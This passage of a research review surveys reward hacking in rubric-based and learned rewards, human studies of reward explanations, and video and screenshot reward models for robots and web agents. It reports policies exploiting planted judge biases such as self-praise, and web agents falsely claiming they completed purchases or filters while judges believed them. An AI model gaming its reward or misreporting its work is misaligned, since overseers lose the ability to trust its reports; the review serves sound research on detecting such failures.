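Missed faults are hard to count when nobody knows how many exist. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known faults. In their test environment, CHERRL, a language model judge scores answers against written criteria, and a second judge adds 0.5 points whenever an answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers separately track the score without this bonus.

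They define the start of hacking as the first training step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the step that comes up most often. The table gives this step for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Planted preference | Instruction-following task | Health task |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
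| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never |

Stopping a trial after 100 steps would have exposed two of the eight faults, and stopping after 500 would have exposed six. In the other two settings, the policy never exploited the fault. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them.

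Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy started exploiting that fault last. For the other four exploited faults, the odds were roughly equal. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only six cases.

Someone also has to notice the exploit. An automated agent that compared answers from early and late in training detected hacking in all six runs, and its best version's estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

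### Repairing the reward and searching again

An obvious repair for an exploit is to retrain the reward model on examples of it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this repair in clinical counselling. They first trained policies for 200 steps on learned rewards for counselling and story writing. The reward scores kept rising, but the counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, more than 90 percent of counselling replies showed at least one of 20 habits that their method had identified as exploits.

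That method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can propose one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then deducts 0.5 points for each penalised habit in an answer. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5.

To repair the reward model, the researchers added about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of roughly 30,000. In each new comparison, a good answer without the habits was preferred to one with them. The retrained reward model was still hacked, mostly through new exploits. Its score rose, while the score on the counselling benchmark rose and then fell. A static test would not have revealed the problem, because the old and new reward models scored almost the same on it, at 78.48 and 78.61 percent.

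Retraining seems to do better in Beigi and colleagues' table, where it cut sycophancy from 67.6 to 43.1 percent. But that experiment counted only the faults that the retraining targeted, while Baldo and colleagues looked for any new habit. Retraining can reduce known faults without making the reward safe to optimise. After a repair, engineers need to search again, and to look for new faults as well as the ones they found the first time.

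### Objections and replies

Searching can be expensive. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. Producing rollouts and updating the network each accounted for about 44 percent of the larger model's cost, so a full rehearsal would nearly double it. Engineers can start with best-of-n, which involves no training, and then move on to small trials. Beigi and colleagues' system took about 72 hours on eight processors. Predicting exploitation from rollouts recorded before training would be cheaper still, if it proves reliable. The real training run can also serve as the test if engineers examine the policy before releasing it.

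Critics also point out that a weak trial policy may miss faults that a stronger one would find, though the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. However, McKinney and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues, who studied hand-written rewards, found that more capable agents sometimes earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In CHERRL, the policy was slow to exploit the format preference, and it could produce that format only 66 percent of the time even when asked to. The safest choice is a trial policy at least as capable as the one engineers plan to deploy.

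Optimising a policy against a faulty reward on a physical robot may damage equipment or injure someone. Simulation avoids this risk, but it can hide faults that depend on real sensors or contact, and the policy may exploit errors in the simulator. Ranking recorded rollouts by their learned reward is safe on any robot, but it covers only behaviour the robot has already shown.

The most serious limitation is that an unsuccessful search proves little. The policy may have lacked time or ability, or the fault may have been harmless in that environment, like the one Michaud and colleagues found in their gridworld reward. Supporters can reply that the result still applies up to the amount of optimisation pressure used in the search, and that engineers can keep the final training within that limit. Engineers can also measure the search's sensitivity by planting known faults in a copy of the reward,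 as CHERRL does. If the search misses several of these, its failure to find other faults is weak evidence that there are none.

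## Do explanations help people judge a reward?

Researchers who explain rewards assume that an explanation will help a person notice a fault in the reward, while researchers who prefer tests doubt it. Only experiments with people can settle this, but Wehner and colleagues used a neural network instead of human readers to score their counterfactual rollouts. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the tester can already recognise correct reasoning about a reward.

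An explanation can help people in several ways that are easy to confuse. A person might learn to predict a reward function's outputs without noticing that they are wrong. They might pick the better of two reward functions without knowing what is wrong with the other, or feel confident without being right. Auditors most need to find faults that nobody has pointed out, and there is the least evidence that explanations help with this.

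### Predicting the reward's values

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people will teach a robot faster if they can see what it has misunderstood about their goal. They developed the idea in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), which describes a robot that infers a person's reward from their behaviour and explains what it has inferred so that the person can correct it. This process works only if people understand the explanation and can tell whether their corrections helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to the second condition than to how agents learn from people.

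Sanneman and Shah tested the first condition in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared many kinds of explanation for rewards with different numbers of features. More features meant a higher mental workload and poorer understanding. Telling people directly what the reward contained worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information took more effort to absorb. The next best method was abstraction, which groups related features. For complex rewards, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

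In a doctoral thesis also titled *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's understanding of a reward matches the robot's actual reward, and found two underlying components. Feature alignment means having the right features and weights in mind, and policy alignment means expecting the right behaviour. Someone may know that a robot loses 10 points for every step through mud and still misjudge which route it will take.

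Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) automatically generated abstractions that group features in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Their method balances complexity (how much information about the features the groups preserve) against distortion (the error in predicting the reward from the groups). For example, suppose a robot's reward is −10 for mud, −9 for sand, 4 for gravel and 5 for road, and all four are equally common.

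| Explanation | Complexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate values | 2 bits | 0 |
| Soft ground −9.5, hard ground 4.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| All ground −2.5 | 0 bits | 7 |

The researchers tested such explanations in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, complexity was correlated with workload, and distortion with how well people knew the features. Distortion was also correlated with how well people understood the right behaviour in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to display clearly.

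These experiments measured how well people learned a reward, and an explanation that is good for learning may be bad for auditing. Suppose a designer groups ten kinds of obstacle together, and the learned reward is correctly −10 for nine of them but wrongly +10 for the tenth. The group's average is −8, which looks like a sensible penalty. An automatic method that groups features by their reward would be more likely to put the tenth kind in a separate group.

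More explanation can also make predictions worse. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a strategy game. Each person saw saliency maps, bars for the different kinds of reward the agent expected, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. But the combination was disproportionately tiring, and in some situations the people who had it were the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

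### Writing a reward without help

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning could write a reward short enough to read in full. The task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

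Participants had an hour to choose a reward, a training algorithm and its settings, and they could train agents to test their choices. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was as good as the best policy for the true goal. Only 47 percent submitted one that also worked when the food and water were in opposite corners.

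One participant's faulty reward shows what often went wrong:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though their order looks reasonable, with the highest reward for the best state and the lowest for the worst. Staying earns 0.3 per step, while an agent that leaves for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back. Most participants (83 percent) judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A heat map or reward tree also shows rewards one step at a time, so it could lead an auditor to make the same mistake.

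Watching trained agents did not reliably correct these errors, and it also led some participants to reject rewards that worked better with some algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 over a full training run with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored about 1,000.

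Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the participants had fitted the reward to their own algorithm and settings. A separate experiment shows how easily this happens. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true performance. Changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07). They measured performance throughout training, so a reward could rank low just because agents learned from it slowly. If an agent learns quickly from a reward, an engineer who watches only that agent in training can easily conclude that the reward is correct.

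### Choosing the better reward

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave practitioners a score to guide them. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward's ranking of rollouts agrees with a person's:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

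For example, suppose a reward gives a car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10 percent risk of crashing has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Computing the coefficient requires a human ranking but not the true reward. Potential shaping does not affect it as long as the compared rollouts have the same distribution of starting states.

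Eleven practitioners used the coefficient to choose between pairs of hand-written rewards for Hungry Thirsty. In every condition, they could read both rewards and watch clips of 12 rollouts that an expert had supposedly ranked. Workload is scored from 1 to 7.

| Help provided | Chose the better reward | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

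Participants who read four numbers and watched the clips did only a little better on average than guessing, which would be right half the time, although three of them made no mistakes without the coefficient. The plot, which shows where the reward and the expert disagree, is the closest thing here to an explanation. The condition with the plot was the favorite of 73 percent of participants, but it raised the share of correct choices by only 2 percentage points over the coefficient alone.

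The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, which also determined which reward counted as better. Participants could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. The study is good evidence that people benefit from a reliable score, but it does not show that they can judge a reward for themselves.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with real human judgments. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander to match the preferences of an expert, one of the researchers. All of them could see the returns their reward gave each pair of clips, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the target 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the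 other five. Those six also reported about 30 percent less workload.

This is a large difference between very small groups. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one of those four had also succeeded, the group's average would have doubled.

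### Finding out what a robot has misunderstood

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directly compared an explanation with a rollout. A robot arm had learned from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. The reward was a weighted sum of four features: keeping the mug upright, staying close to the table, keeping away from a laptop, and keeping away from people. The demonstrations had neglected one feature, and 12 participants gave new demonstrations to correct the learned reward. Each participant worked under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed what it would currently do, or named the feature it was unsure about.

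After the robot named the feature, the rollouts selected with the retrained reward were slightly better, by 2.1 percent of the range between the best and worst rollouts. They were worse by 1.8 percent of that range when the robot gave no guidance and by 1.6 percent when the guidance was a rollout.

Most of this advantage came from the learning algorithm. When the robot named a feature, the algorithm treated the new demonstrations as mainly about that feature and weighted them accordingly. Without this weighting, the reward also got worse in the explanation condition, by 1.7 percent. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

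The participants' own accounts are more informative for auditing. After watching a rollout, they often misidentified the neglected feature, even though the researchers had told them all four goals. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them concentrated on it. Clearly, people can miss a simple fault when they watch a robot, but the explanation gave them the answer rather than helping them find it. It was also always correct, while a real system would sometimes name the wrong feature.

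Participants did not notice much benefit. Their workload was similar in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. Some of those who preferred the rollout found it easier to correct a specific movement than to act on a description.

### What an experiment would have to show

The table shows what each study measured. Feelings include workload, preferences and confidence.

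| Study | Understanding | Finding an undisclosed fault | Choosing or producing a better reward | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations* | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sanneman and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anderson and colleagues | Of the agent | No | No | Yes |
| Booth and colleagues | No | No | Yes, without explanations | No |
| Muslimani and colleagues, 2025 | Self-reported | No | Yes | Yes |
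| Muslimani and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues | No | Only from participants' accounts | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies explained a reward computed by a neural network, so all four outcomes remain untested for such rewards. Researchers have found faults in these networks using heat maps or altered inputs, which is encouraging, but they were experts examining their own systems.

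A better experiment would start with a neural network reward that works well and plant a different fault in each of several copies, for instance by reversing selected labels in the training data. Other copies would be left without a planted fault, because otherwise an auditor who rejected every copy would get a perfect score. Neither the auditors nor the people who prepare the explanations should know which copies are faulty or what kinds of fault to expect.

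The experimenters would then assign auditors at random to rollouts, explanations or both, and give each auditor the same total time. Another group could receive rollouts with explanations taken from a different reward. If this group became more confident but no more accurate, explanations would be persuasive even when wrong. Each auditor would decide whether the reward is safe to use, describe any fault and state their confidence. They would also predict the reward's values for new rollouts and choose between two rewards at a time, which would show whether people who do well on these easier tasks also find more faults.

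Such a study would need far more than 11 or 12 people. Suppose auditors find 50 percent of faults with rollouts and 70 percent with explanations. If each person examines one faulty reward, the study would need about 90 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The faults should include some that affect the policy's behaviour in the training environment, where rollouts can reveal them, and others that appear only after the environment changes, like the one in Michaud and colleagues' gridworld reward. Explanations are likely to help most with the second kind. If auditors who see explanations miss these faults as often as auditors who see only rollouts, explanations add little to what auditors can learn from watching a trial policy.

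## What the reward models of robots and software agents get wrong

Many robot engineers now use a general-purpose reward model instead of learning a new reward for each task. The model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and scores how well the robot carried it out. Developers of software agents, which operate websites and computer programs, do the same with screenshots. Researchers disagree about whether these models are good enough to use for training. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used one to raise a robot arm's success rate at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 percent. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three such models with human judges and found that the models often reward unsafe or careless behaviour.

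### How a model scores a robot video

Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The engineer samples frames from the video and gives them to the model with the instruction. The model then either writes a score as text or passes its internal activations to a small added layer that computes one.

A reward model can give one score at the end of an attempt or a score at each moment. If a robot puts a cup in a sink and then knocks it onto the floor, a single final score only has to be low. Scores at each moment should rise as the cup approaches the sink and drop when the cup falls out. They make it easier for the training algorithm to identify which actions helped, so a policy can learn faster, but the model has many more scores to get right.

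RoboReward scores videos of robots' attempts from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (goal completed). Lee and colleagues trained versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 examples. Most public robot videos show successful demonstrations, so they turned some successes into failures by changing only the instruction or by cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and as failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts from 0 to 100.

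RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 examples with human-checked scores. The table gives the average gap between the model's score and the correct one for some of the 22 models tested. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average gap of 1.2.

| Model | All examples | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
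| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Results vary widely between robots and scenes. GPT-5's gap was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another, so an engineer can't assume that a model with a good average will do well on a particular robot.

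Lee and colleagues then trained policies on a real robot arm with rewards from three sources. In the harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the original policy succeeded in 5 percent of 20 trials. Training raised this to 75 percent with human rewards, 50 percent with RoboReward and 10 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In the drawer task, the success rates after training were 90, 80 and 45 percent, respectively. RoboReward improved both policies, but human rewards improved them more.

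*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that gives credit for progress at every frame. The model also estimates whether the task is complete and which of two videos shows the better attempt. In an expert demonstration with T frames, the progress target for frame t is t/T, so the target halfway through is 0.5. This rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so the model learns from failures by comparison. It is trained to rank a success above a failure at the same task, and a video above a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. The training data include more than a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot.

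Training on comparisons made the final scores much better at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts in videos from new settings. Training on progress alone gave a Kendall's τ of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding recorded failures as well raised it to 0.64. Policies trained on Robometer also outperformed policies trained on RoboReward.

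### Where people and reward models disagree

Tian and colleagues used RoboArena to test three kinds of reward model. ReWiND learns from demonstrations and artificially altered copies of them. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress in each frame. Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model trained on progress labels. The researchers added up each model's rewards over each attempt and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as people did.

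For picking up and placing objects, the three models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77 percent of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to 52 to 62 percent for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50 percent. Adding up the rewards could cause some of the disagreement, because a long rollout can have a higher total than a short one that ends better.

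Individual videos show a more basic problem. The models seem to reward signs of progress that usually accompany success, and to give too little weight to mistakes a person would consider serious. In one video, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured some of the nuts beside the plate while two of the models kept raising their scores.

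Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures. Failures can break equipment, and researchers often delete recordings of them to keep demonstrations clean for training policies. To test this, the team gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions alone hardly helped. Adding videos of the failures raised agreement by about 8 percent on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, agreement rose by about 10 percent only when the examples also included a reward for each moment. The team lacked human scores for single moments, so it had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times. It then kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as people had, and used the scores of the worse attempt.

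The results support the explanation, but the test was easier than real use would be. The descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks used for scoring, and an engineer with a new task would have no such comments. The test also covered only prompting. Training on many failures might work better or worse.

RoboReward offers indirect evidence on whether artificial failures can replace real ones. When the 4-billion-parameter version was trained without artificial failures, which were made by changing instructions and shortening videos, its average gap on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But Lee and colleagues had made most of the benchmark's failures in the same two ways. On RoboArena's real failures, the gap was 0.81 with the artificial failures in training and 0.80 without them. Training on artificial failures made the model more sensitive to instructions, but apparently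 no better at recognising the mistakes robots actually make.

Tian and colleagues point out that people judged these attempts correctly from the same videos. This is their reply to a possible objection that no amount of video would be enough because cameras miss forces and touch. If a reward model has been shown only successes, engineers cannot measure how often it mistakes a failure for a success. This is a problem for another proposal, which is to have reward models report their uncertainty instead of having engineers collect failures.

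### Four ways to separate progress from its appearance

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) introduced RRM-Bench-1K, a static test of 1,117 videos of real robots. The robots ran learned policies on 52 tasks, so the failures arose naturally. People marked the moment of each completion, failed attempt and loss, and a program turned these marks into a correct score over time. This score falls when the robot undoes its work, unlike a count of completed actions.

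In most videos, a robot that moves the right way also achieves the right result. The benchmark therefore includes four contrast suites, each separating success from something that usually accompanies it.

| Suite | What it contrasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | Movement that achieves the result and movement that does not | Wiping a table with nothing in the gripper |
| Constraints | The right object, place and order, and a skilful performance of the wrong task | Putting an object in the wrong place |
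| Persistence | A result that lasts and one that the robot later undoes | Knocking over a shelf after filling it |
| Visibility | A camera that shows the decisive moment and one that does not | An arm that hides the object |

The study covered 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model built to choose between fixed answers. They were best at judging whole rollouts. When attempts at the same task differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The 10% of rollouts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice the usual share of complete successes.

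Final scores were less trustworthy for some other evaluators. In the first two suites, Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol scored few failures at least as high as a typical success, but VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on failures and recoveries, scored half or more of them that high.

No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. The table compares several evaluators with a control that ignores the video and outputs only the share of time that has passed. "Time order" is the correlation between score and time on successful rollouts, and "final ranking" is Kendall's τ for the final scores. The last two columns give the percentage of real falls in progress that the evaluator reported and the percentage of its reported falls that were real.

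| Evaluator | Time order | Final ranking | Real falls reported (%) | Reported falls that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 24 | 70 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24 | 74 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26 | 18 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4 | 21 |
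| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27 | 28 |

About one in ten changes in the correct score was a fall, so random alarms would be right about 10 percent of the time. Robometer's alarms were right 20 percent of the time, which is better than chance but still means that most were false. A monitor on a working robot could raise more false alarms, because the test left out moments when the correct score stayed the same. The general-purpose models in the table were given frames from the whole video and rarely reported a fall. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time instead, it caught 36 percent of the falls, but only 33 percent of its alarms were right.

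How well models detected a loss of progress also depended on its cause. General-purpose models were much better at detecting a dropped object than an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback in any video, but neatly placing an object in the wrong box looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Robometer was among the best at detecting when a robot undid an earlier result, and caught more than half of these cases. In one video, a robot knocked over a shelf of books after 19.6 seconds. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, but VLAC-Cut's final score was higher than before the shelf fell.

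The visibility suite tested whether evaluators detect missing evidence. Nearly all became less accurate when the camera did not show the decisive moment, and none had an option to report that it could not judge. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. General-purpose models might do better if the prompt allowed them to answer "cannot tell". Five specialised models did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with one good view.

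### Why a clock scores 1.000

Developers usually report the time-order correlation as evidence that a reward model measures progress. In a successful rollout, later frames should be closer to the goal, so a good reward should rise with time. But a model that outputs only the elapsed time would also get a perfect correlation.

When rewards are scored by their correlation with time, an accurate reward can score lower than one that only tracks elapsed time. Suppose a robot lifts a cup halfway to a shelf, drops it, and then succeeds. At five equally spaced moments, the correct progress is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which has a correlation of 0.76 with time. A reward model that missed the drop and gave rising values throughout would score closer to 1.

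Time-order correlation can miss large improvements in a reward model. Robometer's correlation was 0.93 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.95 with comparisons and 0.94 with recorded failures, while the quality of its rankings more than doubled. The training labels also encourage dependence on time, because the target t/T is the fraction of time elapsed. On RRM-Bench-1K rollouts that included a setback or ended incomplete, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

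The remedy is to report the clock's result beside the model's and to score falls separately. Overall accuracy is not enough because nine in ten changes are rises. A rule that always predicts a rise beat half of the specialised single-camera models, even on a measure that weighted rises and falls equally.

### Auditing rewards for imagined videos

Some engineers score a robot's actions before it performs them. A video world model takes a first image and a list of actions and generates a video of the likely outcome, which a reward model then scores. This adds another source of error, because a grasp that looks firm in the generated video may slip in reality.

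Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, trained an auditor to predict when such a reward is too high. They generated 32,000 imagined videos and ran the same actions in a simulator. Each action sequence was very short, at most eight commands or 0.4 seconds. A formula combined progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety into a real quality score between 0 and 1. The auditor learned to flag a sequence when three conditions held:

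- the predicted quality was at least 0.58
- the real quality was at most 0.42
- the gap between them was at least 0.20

For new sequences, the auditor uses only the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty and some simple measurements of the imagined video. This differs from Beigi and colleagues' Auditor for language models, which uses the reward model's internal activity.

In one experiment, the auditor helped choose training examples for a robot policy. Each of 384 test situations had an existing action sequence and four alternatives. Choosing the sequence with the highest predicted reward replaced the existing one 310 times, and 219 of the replacements were actually worse. The full method made a replacement only if its predicted advantage was above 0.15 and the auditor's risk score was at most 0.50. It made 111 replacements, of which 59 were worse. The average real quality of the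 chosen sequences was almost the same either way (0.460), because the stricter rule also excluded many improvements.

The auditor ranked an error of the flagged kind above another replacement 77 percent of the time, but the test contained only 23 such errors. Policies trained on examples selected with the auditor succeeded in 76.25 percent of simulated trials, compared with 74.78 percent without the auditor and 73.25 percent with the existing sequences. The gain from the auditor was small, but it appeared in all three training runs.

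Kong and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot, where it scored recorded videos instead of imagined ones. The number of selected attempts that completed the task without a collision or similar mistake rose from 35 to 42 out of 60. In one case, the highest-scoring attempt pushed a block to its target but hit an obstacle, and the auditor rejected it.

### Judges of web and computer use

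A software agent leaves a record of screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Developers can write a program to check the result of each task, but these programs take work to write and often reject valid answers. Many developers therefore ask a language model to judge the record. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with experts on 1,302 records from web agents.

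Of the attempts that the best judge, based on GPT-4o, marked as successful, 69.8 percent really were. It identified 83.1 percent of the real successes. Of the attempts that the programs supplied with the tasks marked as successful, 83.8 percent really were, but these programs identified only 55.9 percent of the real successes. One program, for example, rejected a full sentence that named the right national park because it accepted only the name.

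The judges often accepted the agent's claims. In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It found the cereal but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed.

These judges are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 records from websites, phones and desktop computers. The models accepted failed attempts much more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time and the average judge 52 percent, which is about chance. Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these cases, so ordinary records are easier. *From Confident Closing to Silent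 Failure* (2026) found that giving judges the full specification of each customer-service task did not help them tell real successes from false ones.

Screenshots may also leave out the evidence needed to tell whether a task was done correctly. According to *CUARewardBench* (2025), reward models for computer use normally receive only screenshots. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language model judge with programs that read the exact state of each application. The programs' verdicts matched people's on 113 of 120 tasks, while the judge's matched on 95, partly because a nearly correct result can look right on the screen.

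Narrow questions are easier to judge. In *ShellBench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol checked agents' work one criterion at a time, and its decisions matched people's in 250 of 278 cases, but it passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had marked as failed. Small error rates also add up when a task requires many decisions. If each decision is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all the decisions on a task that requires ten will be right only about 35 percent of the time.

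The best evidence for training on a judge comes from *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, adding more screenshots from a record made verdicts worse even when the decisive one was always present, while adding meaningless images did not. The system therefore turns the record into a written timeline, looks for the screenshot that should settle the question, and examines only that one. On new tasks, agents trained on its scores succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average than agents trained on the usual checking programs, with a standard error of 1.15. The result is more convincing because the checking programs themselves measured success, which favoured the agents trained on them. But each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 tasks for training and testing.

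SeekJudge was much less reliable at judging single steps. The best version found 43 percent of the wrong steps, and about half of the steps it flagged as wrong were correct. The agents in the main experiment received only an average of the step scores, so its result does not support using the scores to reward each action separately.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Choosing the best of several attempts requires only ranking them correctly, which the strongest evaluators usually do. Filtering training data is also reasonable when a few bad examples do little harm, but the quality of the filtered data depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of successes and 15 percent of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, 84 percent of the accepted ones are real successes. If only a tenth succeed, the figure falls to 37 percent. Filtering therefore works worst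 for new and difficult tasks, where engineers most need it.

Training on verdicts has worked in small experiments with Lee and colleagues' robot and Wan and colleagues' agents. Training on moment-by-moment credit is riskier because it pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores well, even when the credit comes from movement or elapsed time rather than a result. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no evaluator they tested meets the requirements for this use.

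Potential shaping is a safer way to use such credit. If a trustworthy signal at the end shows whether the task succeeded, engineers can use the progress estimate as the potential Φ. Mistakes in Φ may then slow training, but they do not change which policy is best. This protection is lost if the success signal comes from the same faulty model.

Monitoring a robot while it works is not yet reliable either. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on 100 videos, 70 of which showed failures. They report an average F1 score of 0.81 for detecting failures, where F1 combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that are correct. But if failures count as the positive class, labeling all 100 videos as failures would give an F1 of about 0.82.

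### Explanation tools for these models

Researchers have mostly explained these models by plotting the score over time next to the video. The plots make some faults obvious, such as a score that keeps rising after nuts spill on the table. They show when the model went wrong but not what it was responding to.

Altering a reward model's inputs helps show what its score depends on. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues paired every video with every instruction and checked whether only matching pairs scored high. This test reveals a model that rewards any competent movement regardless of the instruction. Lù and colleagues removed either the screenshot or the text description of the page from a judge's input. The judge was right more often about success with the screenshot alone than with both, which suggests that the extra text interfered with its judgments. A simple test for dependence on time would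 be to repeat the last frame of a video and see whether the score keeps rising.

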